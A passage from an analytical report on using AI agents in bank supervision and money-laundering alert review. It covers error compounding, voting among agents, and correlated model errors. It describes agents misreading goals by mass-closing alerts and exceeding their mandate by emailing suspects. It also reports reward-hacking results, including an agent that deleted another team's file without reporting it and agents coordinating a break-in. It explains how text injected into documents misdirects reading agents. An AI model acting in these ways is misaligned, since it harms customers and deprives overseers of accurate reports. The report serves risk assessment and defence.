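*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) notes that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be plausible after-the-fact justifications, and that many existing methods never check whether the evidence available at the time supports each step. Such a check would catch an agent that claimed more than its documents showed, but it would pass the draft in case A, whose claims match the documents the agent had.

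The authority could compare the execution log with a list of everything in the file to find that the agent did not read the June report. But a bank's file may hold thousands of documents, most of them irrelevant to any one finding, and the authority could not tell from the list which unread document mattered.

Human examiners also skip documents, usually far more than agents do, and their explanations may be no more faithful than a model's. Agents may well miss fewer documents, but an authority that uses the same agent and search method everywhere could miss the same kind of document at every bank. Among thirty examiners with different habits, one probably always asks for the auditors' follow-up.

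### Checking a finding against its sources

A practical reply to these concerns is that an examiner can check a finding against its sources, and if it holds up, what went on inside the model hardly matters. Courts and scientific journals treat arguments in much the same way.

An examiner can check much of a draft finding without trusting the agent's reasoning trace. They can check a ratio by finding the two numbers and dividing, and a quotation by opening the page and reading the paragraphs around it. Each check takes minutes. If every factual sentence in a draft came with a page reference, the examiner could verify most of them in an afternoon.

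The statement that the risk committee "did not discuss the lapse" is harder to check, because an examiner cannot confirm an absence from a single page. The examiner would have to read all the committee's minutes for the period, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

Judgements of quality are even harder to check. Suppose the draft adds that the board does not challenge management enough, and cites 14 recorded questions about credit in 60 sets of minutes. The examiner can confirm the count, but it does not establish that 14 is too few, because the minutes may leave out most of the discussion and a well-briefed board may have less to ask. The sources can show that the agent's reading is permissible, but not that the agent would have judged another bank the same way on the same minutes.

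The authority can get part of the explanation it needs by experiment. It could remove the bank's name and last year's finding from the file, rerun the review several times, and see whether the judgement changes by more than it does between identical runs. This turns the hint test into a routine check that does not rely on the trace, but it only works for influences that somebody thinks to remove.

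Checking sources helps least in judging the agent's choice of what to examine, because no sentence in the draft describes that choice. The authority needs a second selection to compare with the agent's. Before opening the draft, an examiner could list the areas and documents they would have looked at, then read whatever the agent left out. In case A, an examiner who asked for the auditors' follow-up would have found the 400 files. Making the list and reading the extra documents would take up some of the time the agents had saved.

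## Multi-step planning: how errors build up and plans go beyond their mandate

Leaving the auditors' report unread in case A was one bad choice, and an examiner could repair the damage by asking for the report. A plan contains many choices, and later ones build on earlier ones, so a poor choice of comparison banks distorts every ratio and ranking after it. A longer plan gives agents more chances to make a mistake like this, pursue the wrong goal or do something that nobody authorised.

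### The reliability of a chain

The simplest model treats a plan as a chain in which every step has to be right. Suppose each of n steps succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the steps before it. The first two steps both succeed with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

P(whole chain succeeds) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time has a 51.2% chance of completing three steps without a mistake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 99% per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake is 36.6%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that, at 99% per step, this chance drops below one half at 69 steps. If an agent in case B makes 25 tool calls for each alert and gets each call right 99% of the time, it handles about 78% of alerts without a mistake.

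Checking improves these figures. Suppose a check after every step catches and corrects a share c of the errors. A step then ends up right in one of two ways. Either the agent got it right the first time, with probability p, or the agent got it wrong and the check repaired it, with probability (1 − p)c. The success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p)c

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time (p) and a check catches 90% of its errors (c), each step is right 99.9% of the time after the check, and all of a hundred steps are right 90.5% of the time. If the check catches only half the errors, all hundred steps are right 60.6% of the time. To get all hundred right 99% of the time, the check would have to catch about 99% of the errors.

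An automatic check that good would be hard to build. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in long agent runs that people had already annotated. The highest success rates were 26.8% on software-engineering runs and 32.3% on runs in which the agent operated a computer. The six included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have since had successors. A small model that the researchers trained for the task did better than all six. Finding the first mistake in a finished run is harder than checking one step as it happens, so these percentages are not estimates of c, but they do suggest that 90% is ambitious.

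The formula for checking also does not account for mistakes that the agent and the check may share. A second copy of the same model checking the work may misread an ambiguous payment code as the first copy did, and voting among several copies has the same weakness.

### How far the formula misleads

Real plans break the assumptions behind pⁿ. Some errors do no harm, agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, and one wrong step can make the next more likely to be wrong. The true success rate can therefore be well above or well below pⁿ, depending on which effect is strongest.

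The clearest evidence that the formula can be too pessimistic is a test of office-style tasks by the software company Postman. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models jobs such as renewing an expired login and fetching a reading, first singly and then in chains of up to 20. The models completed 93% of the single jobs and 74% of the 20-job chains, or 61% of the chains if those that no model passed are included. Multiplying the pass rates of the single jobs gives a prediction 33 percentage points below the models' actual result.

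How the researchers graded the chains probably explains part of that gap. They checked only the final result and the earlier jobs that something later depended on, and they deliberately kept such dependencies sparse. An agent could therefore skip a job or get it wrong and still pass. In much real work, too, only some errors affect later steps. If an agent in case B misreads a customer's phone number, the error probably affects nothing else, but if it misreads the country a payment went to, the whole investigation may go wrong.

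In 77% of the failed runs, excluding chains that no model passed, the agent did the work correctly but then gave the wrong final answer. An agent in case A could likewise calculate a ratio correctly but put a different number in the draft. An examiner could easily catch this error by comparing the two numbers.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports evidence in the other direction, based on 23,392 attempts by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks but 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33.0% (0.758⁴) that the formula predicts. The paper attributes the shortfall to agents persisting in their errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that has made no mistakes so far should be as likely to get through the next stretch as one starting fresh. The longer tasks may have had harder steps, or small errors that don't matter in a short task may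 have caused failures later in a long one. Across all ten models, however, the average success rate fell less than the formula predicts, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, compared with a prediction of about 34% (0.763⁴).

If errors come in bunches, the formula can underestimate both how many runs are error-free and how badly the others go wrong. At an error rate of 1%, a hundred-step run contains one wrong step on average. If the wrong steps fall at random, 63% of runs contain at least one. If they come in bunches of ten, only about 10% of runs contain any, but those runs are probably ruined. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly reports that runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

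Rahman and colleagues measured this bunching in software-engineering and computer-use runs. After a wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong than after a correct one. In the full set of 2,518 runs, which also included scientific data analysis, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of them. Hard tasks probably produce more first mistakes and more later ones, so the first mistake may not have caused all the others.

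Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Agents writing software often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because a faulty program crashes or fails a test. Agents operating a computer were more likely to notice an error and then stay stuck, because the system gave them less feedback. Bank supervision probably also gives agents little feedback. An agent in case B that closes a real laundering case gets no error message. An agent in case A that compares a bank with the wrong group still gets a full set of plausible ratios. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the result of such early errors as "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong", since the agent treats its earlier work as correct in each later step.

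The risk of failure also changes over the course of a task. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) concludes that the failure rate is highest at the start and then falls. One likely reason is that an agent that has misunderstood a task tends to fail early, so the runs that last are mostly on tasks the agent can do. Ord had earlier proposed, in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, that agents fail at a constant rate, much as radioactive atoms decay. Both essays draw on measurements by METR, which compares how often AI models complete a task with how long the task takes a human expert. Ord withdrew his proposal after a reanalysis of those measurements.

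For an agent with a given success rate on long tasks, a declining failure rate implies more failures on short tasks than a constant one. If its failure rate were constant, an agent that completes half of all tasks that would take a person ten hours would reach 99% reliability on nine-minute tasks. With the typical decline that Ord reports, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. A different curve fits the data slightly better and gives a figure 20 times longer, or about ten minutes. Ord therefore calls the 99% figures "deeply uncertain", but a bank that uses an agent to close alerts needs reliability closer to 99% than to 50%.

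Newer models don't remove the uncertainty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its task set gives unreliable results above 16 hours. Strong test results also may not carry over to ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

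The formula still helps explain why a 99% success rate per step can be inadequate. But its estimate of how often the agents go wrong could be far too high or far too low, so it cannot replace measuring the error rate on a reworked sample of alerts.

### Wrong steps, misread goals and steps outside the mandate

The discussion so far has covered plans that fail because a step is wrong. A plan can also fail when every step works as the agent intended, because the agent misread the goal or did something it had no authority to do. Case B can illustrate all three kinds of failure.

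Suppose an alert concerns a payment by a furniture importer. The agent opens the file of another customer with almost the same name, finds ten years of unremarkable trade and closes the alert. It was doing the investigation the bank wanted and had permission for every action it took, but it opened the wrong file. Anyone who compared the customer number on the alert with the one on the file would catch the error.

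Suppose the bank has 9,000 open alerts and tells the agents to reduce the backlog by the end of the month. The bank wants them to investigate faster, but the agents aim only to lower the number of open alerts. They close the 6,000 oldest, noting on each that the customer has made no further unusual payments. The notes are all true, the agents are allowed to close alerts, and the backlog falls by two thirds. A reviewer who checks whether each step followed the plan will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the plan's goal.

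An agent can also understand the goal and still exceed its mandate. For example, an agent investigating a large transfer might email the customer to ask what the money was for. The answer might settle the matter, but the bank gave the agent email to write to colleagues, and a customer who is laundering money would now know that the bank is investigating. Many countries make this kind of tipping-off a crime.

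An agent can lose track of its limits during a long plan. When the running record grows too long for the model to take in, the program often summarises it. *The Horizon Gap* explains that a summary designed to keep whatever helps with the task can drop a safety constraint that has not come up yet. An instruction never to contact customers, recorded at the first step, might be missing by the eightieth, when the agent first has a reason to write to one.

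These failures need different remedies, so a bank that only adds more checking will miss some of them. Checking each step against the evidence catches the wrong file but not the backlog problem, which requires the bank to state its goal better and look at what happened to the alerts. The surest remedy for the email is a technical limit on whom the agent can write to, which works even if the agent loses the instruction.

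### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If developers measure those results poorly, the model can learn to exploit the measure. A deployed agent can likewise exploit any target or automatic check that stands in for what people want.

Suppose the bank's software accepts a closed alert only if the file contains three sources and a hundred words of explanation. An agent could attach the three shortest documents it finds and write a hundred words about them without properly investigating the alert. It may do this even when clearly instructed to investigate, so the problem differs from an innocent misreading of the goal. Human analysts with a daily quota sometimes do the same, but agents could do it to thousands of files overnight.

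Such behaviour is common in tests. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could not measure the model's ability straightforwardly, because the result depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

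The security company Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison between models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table combines figures from both sources.

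| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One scenario resembles the backlog in case B. Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

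The differences are large enough to matter when a bank chooses a model, but small gaps in the table mean little. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the top of that range is close to Gemini 4 Neon's score. The rates also apply only to these 25 scenarios. A bank that runs GPT-6.2 Astra on 10,000 alerts should not expect 80 improper closures, because the bank's instructions and checks may make cheating much easier or much harder than Gray Swan's did.

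Other experiments suggest that circumstances matter a great deal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Once agents had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If the agents in case B can read one another's closed files, the others could copy one badly closed alert, and reopening that alert might not stop the copying.

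Two tests of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model at the top of the table, gave very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in simulated cybersecurity tests with the model's protective filters off, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither test involved anything like a bank's alerts, and a bank would be unwise to rely on a score of zero from a single test.

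### The FSB's list of agent risks

The FSB's June consultation report lists the risks that agents create or amplify at financial institutions, starting with unauthorised actions. An agent pursues its goals on its own and can change them as it learns from its surroundings, so it may do something illegal, unethical or unauthorised.

The FSB attributes agents' erroneous actions to goals that differ from the institution's, missing information, and reward hacking, among other causes. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, and some errors appear only once the agent is working on live systems. The FSB considers errors very difficult to detect as they happen, and suggests that a bank may sometimes need another AI system to detect them.

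The rest of the list covers leaks of sensitive data, disruption of the systems an agent connects to, human oversight that cannot keep up in real time, and attacks such as memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information in the material an agent relies on. The FSB also warns that several agents may interact in unexpected ways, even without colluding.

The list is sensible, but it doesn't indicate how likely each risk is. Its category of erroneous actions also groups the wrong file with the backlog, although a bank would have to fix them differently.

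### Why reversibility matters

The FSB warns that overriding or remedying an unauthorised action can be "difficult or impossible". The difficulty depends on the action. In case A, the authority can withdraw a draft finding, losing only some of an examiner's time. If it publishes the finding and later corrects it, depositors may already have moved their money and investors may have sold their shares.

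The same applies in case B, even where the software has an undo button. An action is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake while its effects can still be undone. The bank can lift a freeze on an account in a minute, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment or failed to pay staff. It can reopen a closed alert, but the money may have left the country months ago.

Agents increasingly have tools for actions that are hard to undo. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. The share of use involving tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software work accounts for about 90% of downloads, so the trend mostly reflects how programmers use agents. But Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions, and tracked them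 as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

A small, correctable mistake can affect many customers if it goes unnoticed for long. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product and settle about four in five cases the same day. The agents followed an out-of-date policy that remained in their document store, so they demanded extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. An internal audit eventually found the problem, which testing had missed, but those customers had already spent time on the extra checks.

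The consequences are more serious when the outcome is a refusal. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the actual reasons for the decision. Guda and colleagues point out that if an agent based its decision on reasons other than those stated, the inaccurate notice has already gone out by the time anyone discovers the error. The lender then has to find the affected applicants and remedy the error.

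It therefore makes sense to concentrate checks on the steps that are hardest to undo, and a long plan may contain only a few of them. Suppose 98 steps of investigation lead up to freezing an account and notifying the customer. Asking a person to approve those last two actions takes far less work than checking all 100 steps. But if each earlier step is right 99% of the time, the simple formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of them was wrong. Many of those errors will be harmless, but using the wrong customer's file is not, and a freeze based on it can look reasonable to someone who reads only the agent's summary. Before approving the freeze, the reviewer should use the original records to confirm at least whose account it is and where the money went.

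## Distributed decisions: several agents, several institutions, few models

In case A, the drafting agent works from another agent's summary of the bank's returns and never reads the returns themselves. An error can enter the finding as it passes from one agent to the other, even if both do their jobs properly.

### A caveat lost between agents

Suppose an orchestrating agent runs the review, tells each of the other agents what to deliver, and passes the results along. The bank's liquidity ratio compares the assets it could sell quickly with the cash it might have to pay out in a crisis.

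1. The orchestrator asks the reader, the agent that handles the bank's returns, for the ratio in each of the last eight quarters.
2. The reader finds that the ratio fell from 148% to 117% in the latest quarter. It also finds a footnote explaining that the bank has changed how it classifies some business deposits, so the latest figure is not comparable with the earlier ones. It fills in the table and writes this warning underneath.
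3. The orchestrator's template for the analyst, the agent that compares banks, accepts only numbers. It passes on the table without the warning.
4. The analyst calculates a fall of 31 percentage points. None of the eight similar banks fell by more than 6.
5. The drafter writes that the bank's liquidity "deteriorated sharply, and far more than at comparable banks".

Each agent's own record looks sound. The reader reported the footnote, the orchestrator delivered the required table, the analyst's arithmetic is right, and the draft matches the analysis. Checking each agent's output against its inputs would not catch the mistake, because the handover template dropped the warning. Someone may have written that template a year earlier, for banks that had not reclassified anything. Han's point that orchestration is a hidden layer of policy applies here, since a formatting choice determined what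 the authority would believe.

An examiner who compared the draft with the reader's output would quickly see the problem. The authority could also attach each figure's warnings in a field that later agents cannot remove, although the drafter would still decide how much weight to give them. A single agent doing the whole review would probably have had access to the footnote when it wrote the finding. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic drawback of teamwork. One agent can keep everything in a single memory, but agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, and some of it gets lost.

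Finding the cause of a failure afterwards is difficult. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of the runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. In the liquidity example, it isn't even clear that a single agent was responsible. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because several causes often interact.

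Agents may also pass information along routes that nobody designed. In July 2026, according to METR, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, concludes that agents are more likely to act in ways people did not intend as they take on complex tasks with little human involvement, alone or in groups. In case A, the authority needs the execution log to find out which agents exchanged information, because the orchestration chart shows only which ones were meant to.

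### What a vote among agents is worth

A common safeguard is to give several agents the same job and take the majority answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes this kind of design to achieve reliability through redundancy and consensus instead of better individual agents.

Suppose three agents each decide whether an alert in case B deserves investigation. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so knowing that one agent is wrong about an alert says nothing about the other two. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

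0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three agents each judge alerts correctly 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, which nearly halves the error rate. With five such agents, the vote would be right 94.2% of the time. But if the three always err on the same alerts, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of alerts contain something that fools every agent, and the agents' other mistakes are independent. If each agent is still right 80% of the time overall, a majority vote of three is right 86.9% of the time. Adding agents corrects more of their independent mistakes, but accuracy can't exceed 90% because every agent gets the same 10% of alerts wrong.

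The 80% is also an average over all alerts, most of which are harmless, so an agent can be right most of the time and still miss most of the laundering. Suppose each agent escalates 40% of the real cases and 10% of the harmless alerts, and the agents' mistakes are again independent.

| Rule | Real cases escalated | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 40% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 35.2% | 2.8% |
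| Any one of three can escalate | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The majority vote catches less laundering than a single agent because each agent misses a real case more than half the time, so at least two of the three usually miss it. A bank that worries mainly about missed cases would do better to let any one agent escalate. With 9,900 harmless alerts, that would send about 2,680 of them to investigators, compared with 990 for a single agent. If the agents always make the same mistakes, all three rules give the results in the first row, and the bank gains nothing from paying for the two extra agents.

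### How often models make the same mistake

A bank might use models from different companies in the hope that their mistakes will be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other covering 349 models and 12,032 questions.

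In the smaller group of models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

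Mistakes in the answer keys could account for some of this. When the key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, so accurate models in particular will seem to share errors. The 60% also can't be used directly in the voting formula. When the only choices are to close or escalate an alert, two agents that are both wrong always agree, so a bank needs to know how often they are wrong about the same alerts.

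In the same study, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, a task closer to an agent's judgement of a customer or a board. The models' ratings again tended to deviate from human ratings in the same direction. People can reasonably disagree about a résumé, so a deviation is not always an error.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern in financial decisions. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's response that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the rest was across models. The remaining behaviour was more alike in pairs of models that were more capable on general tests.

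Ross and colleagues use a formula that resembles the limit on voting:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour, ρ is the average correlation between models, and N is the number of models. Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging more such models could remove at most about half of the variance.

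Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, whereas Ross and colleagues found no significant effect. However, Ross and colleagues compared only 21 pairs drawn from the same seven models, so their result is weak evidence that the provider doesn't matter. A bank that switches to a second provider probably gains some independence, but much less than the formula for independent agents predicts. It may gain least if it chooses the two best models on the market.

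### When a team of agents beats one agent

The best-known study of how teams of agents fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent*, they collected more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the three groups these fall into: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. The template in the liquidity example would count as a design flaw.

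The researchers think better models alone would not fix all of these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. Better organisation may not be enough either. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that clearer roles and better orchestration did not solve the problem on their own in an earlier version of the study, which covered five frameworks and 150 tasks.

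An authority cannot tell from a list of failures whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested this in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and the system merged their outputs. In another, a central agent coordinated and checked the work. In the other two, agents talked directly to one another, with a coordinator in one case and without in the other. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and computing budget.

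The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a centrally coordinated team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, a relative gain that would raise a score of 30 to about 54. On a planning game in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Web research improved by 9.2% when agents could talk to one another directly.

Case A includes both kinds of work. Two agents can read the returns and the minutes at the same time. Choosing comparison banks, calculating the differences and drafting the finding form a sequence, and splitting these steps between agents creates handovers like the one that lost the footnote. The results suggest that the authority should divide the reading and give the rest to one agent, although none of the six tasks was bank supervision.

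Teams also tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks, so an authority that builds a team of agents this year may find that a single agent using a newer model does better next year. The study's statistical model identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is more useful for choosing an arrangement than for predicting how well that arrangement will work.

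Larger teams also cost more to run. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams of agents building web applications and found that each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent processed more text because it had to coordinate more. The amount of text is a measure of cost, so the best team size for quality may be different.

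### The same model on both sides of an examination

The discussion so far has assumed that one institution controls all the agents. But several companies can contribute to a bank's decision, as in the sanctions example, and the authority that examines the bank may rely on the same language model as the bank.

Suppose the agents in case B miss one real laundering case in five, and the authority uses its own agent to recheck the alerts they closed. The authority's agent also misses one in five. Out of 500 real cases, the bank's agents miss 100. If the authority's agent makes independent mistakes, it finds 80 of those, and 20 (4% of all real cases) get past both. If both run on the same model and miss exactly the same cases, the recheck finds none, and the authority would wrongly conclude that the bank's agents had made no mistakes.

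The overlap would rarely be that complete, because the two institutions would give the model different instructions and data. Using a different model would reduce it further, though the studies of shared errors suggest limits to this. The authority would gain more from evidence that does not pass through a language model, such as a sample of alerts that human investigators have re-examined or a list of customers whom the courts later convicted.

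The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how a flaw in a widely used model or data library could lead many banks to misjudge the same risk and misprice their loans. It compares this with the period before the 2008 crisis, when the market as a whole mispriced risk. An authority normally spots outliers by comparing banks with their peers, but this does not work if they all make the same mistake.

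Shared models can also affect customers. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the difference is reasonable, since a weak applicant should do badly with most employers. But if one bank's agents wrongly treat a customer as suspicious, other banks' agents could do the same, and the customer would have trouble opening an account anywhere.

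A provider's failure could also stop the agents at many institutions at once. The Bank of England's November record mentions recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how one company's problems can affect many financial firms. The UK's legal regime for critical third parties lets the authorities oversee outside companies on which the financial system depends. In April, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, had complained that the regime's powers were "sitting unused". The Treasury expected to choose the first companies during the year. The Bank of England now expects the regime to only partly address some of the risks from advanced AI. From March 2027, new reporting rules will give UK authorities a clearer view of which outside companies each firm depends on.

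### Writing for the machine that reads

Once banks know that an agent reads their submissions, they have an incentive to write for it, so they will probably do so. Banks have always chosen their words carefully for human examiners, but an agent may let them test their wording before they submit it. If the authority's agent runs on a commercial model, a bank can buy access to the same model, use it to look for weaknesses in a draft report, and reword the report until the model finds none. The bank could do this a hundred times in an afternoon without writing anything false.

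Experiments with trading agents suggest that such rewording could work. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, a competitor changed how market data was presented but not the numbers, and the agents set different prices. In another, researchers generated fake financial news and refined it according to how the agent reacted, much as a bank might refine a report. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. Trading agents act on short news items, so an agent that reads a long report may respond differently.

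A bank can adjust its documents to improve any measure that the authority takes from them. Suppose an agent counts how often directors question management, and a low count leads to a finding about a weak board. The secretary can then start recording every small question in the minutes, which raises the count while the board stays as passive as before. Keeping the measure secret helps for a while, but banks can compare the findings they receive and work out what produced them.

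A more direct attack is to put text in a document that misdirects the agent reading it. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents as text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. A passage that few people would notice might then lead the agent to skip a section or treat a problem as already resolved.

Banks have good reasons not to try this on their supervisor, which can punish them severely for misleading it. A customer laundering money in case B has much less to lose and wants the agents to close the alert. The agents read invoices, contracts and web pages that this customer may have written.

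A team of agents can make such an attack harder to notice. If the text misleads the agent that reads it, that agent passes on an ordinary-looking summary, and the agents after it never see the original text. Their records look as clean as those in the liquidity example. Someone has to go back to the original document to find the cause.

### Herding under stress

Suppose a rumour spreads one morning that a mid-sized bank has lost heavily on property loans. At five other banks, agents that manage short-term lending read the same news, and each recommends not renewing overnight loans to the bank. Each recommendation is prudent on its own, but by the afternoon the bank has lost funding it could have kept if the lenders had waited a day, although none of them decided to make it fail. Human treasurers have done the same in past crises, but agents could do it faster, and with fewer exceptions if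 they run on similar models.

An authority's agent could add to the problem by reading the same news, flagging the bank, and then counting the five withdrawals as further evidence of trouble. The authority would then seem to have six separate warnings, although all of them come from one rumour.

Evidence from simulated markets suggests that similar behaviour is harmful mainly when the shared information is wrong. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models kept prices near an asset's underlying value and formed bubbles less readily than people, although their strategies also varied less. Ross and colleagues tested both situations in a simulated market where agents running on the same model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The larger the agents' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

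They then added eight pieces of commentary to what every agent read in each round, all claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With only agents in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was neutral, but with the misleading commentary the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

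These figures probably overstate the danger in real markets. The commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether the agents would follow instructions. There were no human traders to profit from the mistake, and the experiment included only three runs of each condition. Still, the results show how the same agents can steady a market at one time and disrupt it at another.

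In a 2025 analysis, the Bank of England warned that AI could lead traders to hold similar positions and sell them at the same time in a crisis. It also said AI might help, for example by improving risk management so that fewer firms are caught out by a fall in prices, or by making portfolios more customised so that they move less closely together. In April 2026, the Bank told Parliament that it was testing for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its Financial Policy Committee had concluded that month that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the financial system.

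In June, the BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank began work on a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers (*Project Logos*, 2026). The project aims to compare the models with simpler rule-based traders and find out what makes the models act alike. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

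In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised possible remedies. One is to build public policy objectives into agents' goals. Another is a safeguard like a circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically when prices move too far, or a kill switch, which would stop or limit trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden asked whether such safeguards are needed but did not commit the Bank to introducing them.

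Circuit breakers suit an exchange, where one operator can stop all trading. Adrian cautioned in a contribution to the ECB's 2026 forum on central banking that they may work less well in private or fragmented markets. Circuit breakers would not help the bank in the rumour example, because overnight loans are private agreements that nobody can halt centrally. An authority would need to learn quickly that several lenders were withdrawing at once, then talk to them or arrange emergency funding.

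### When dividing the work makes it safer

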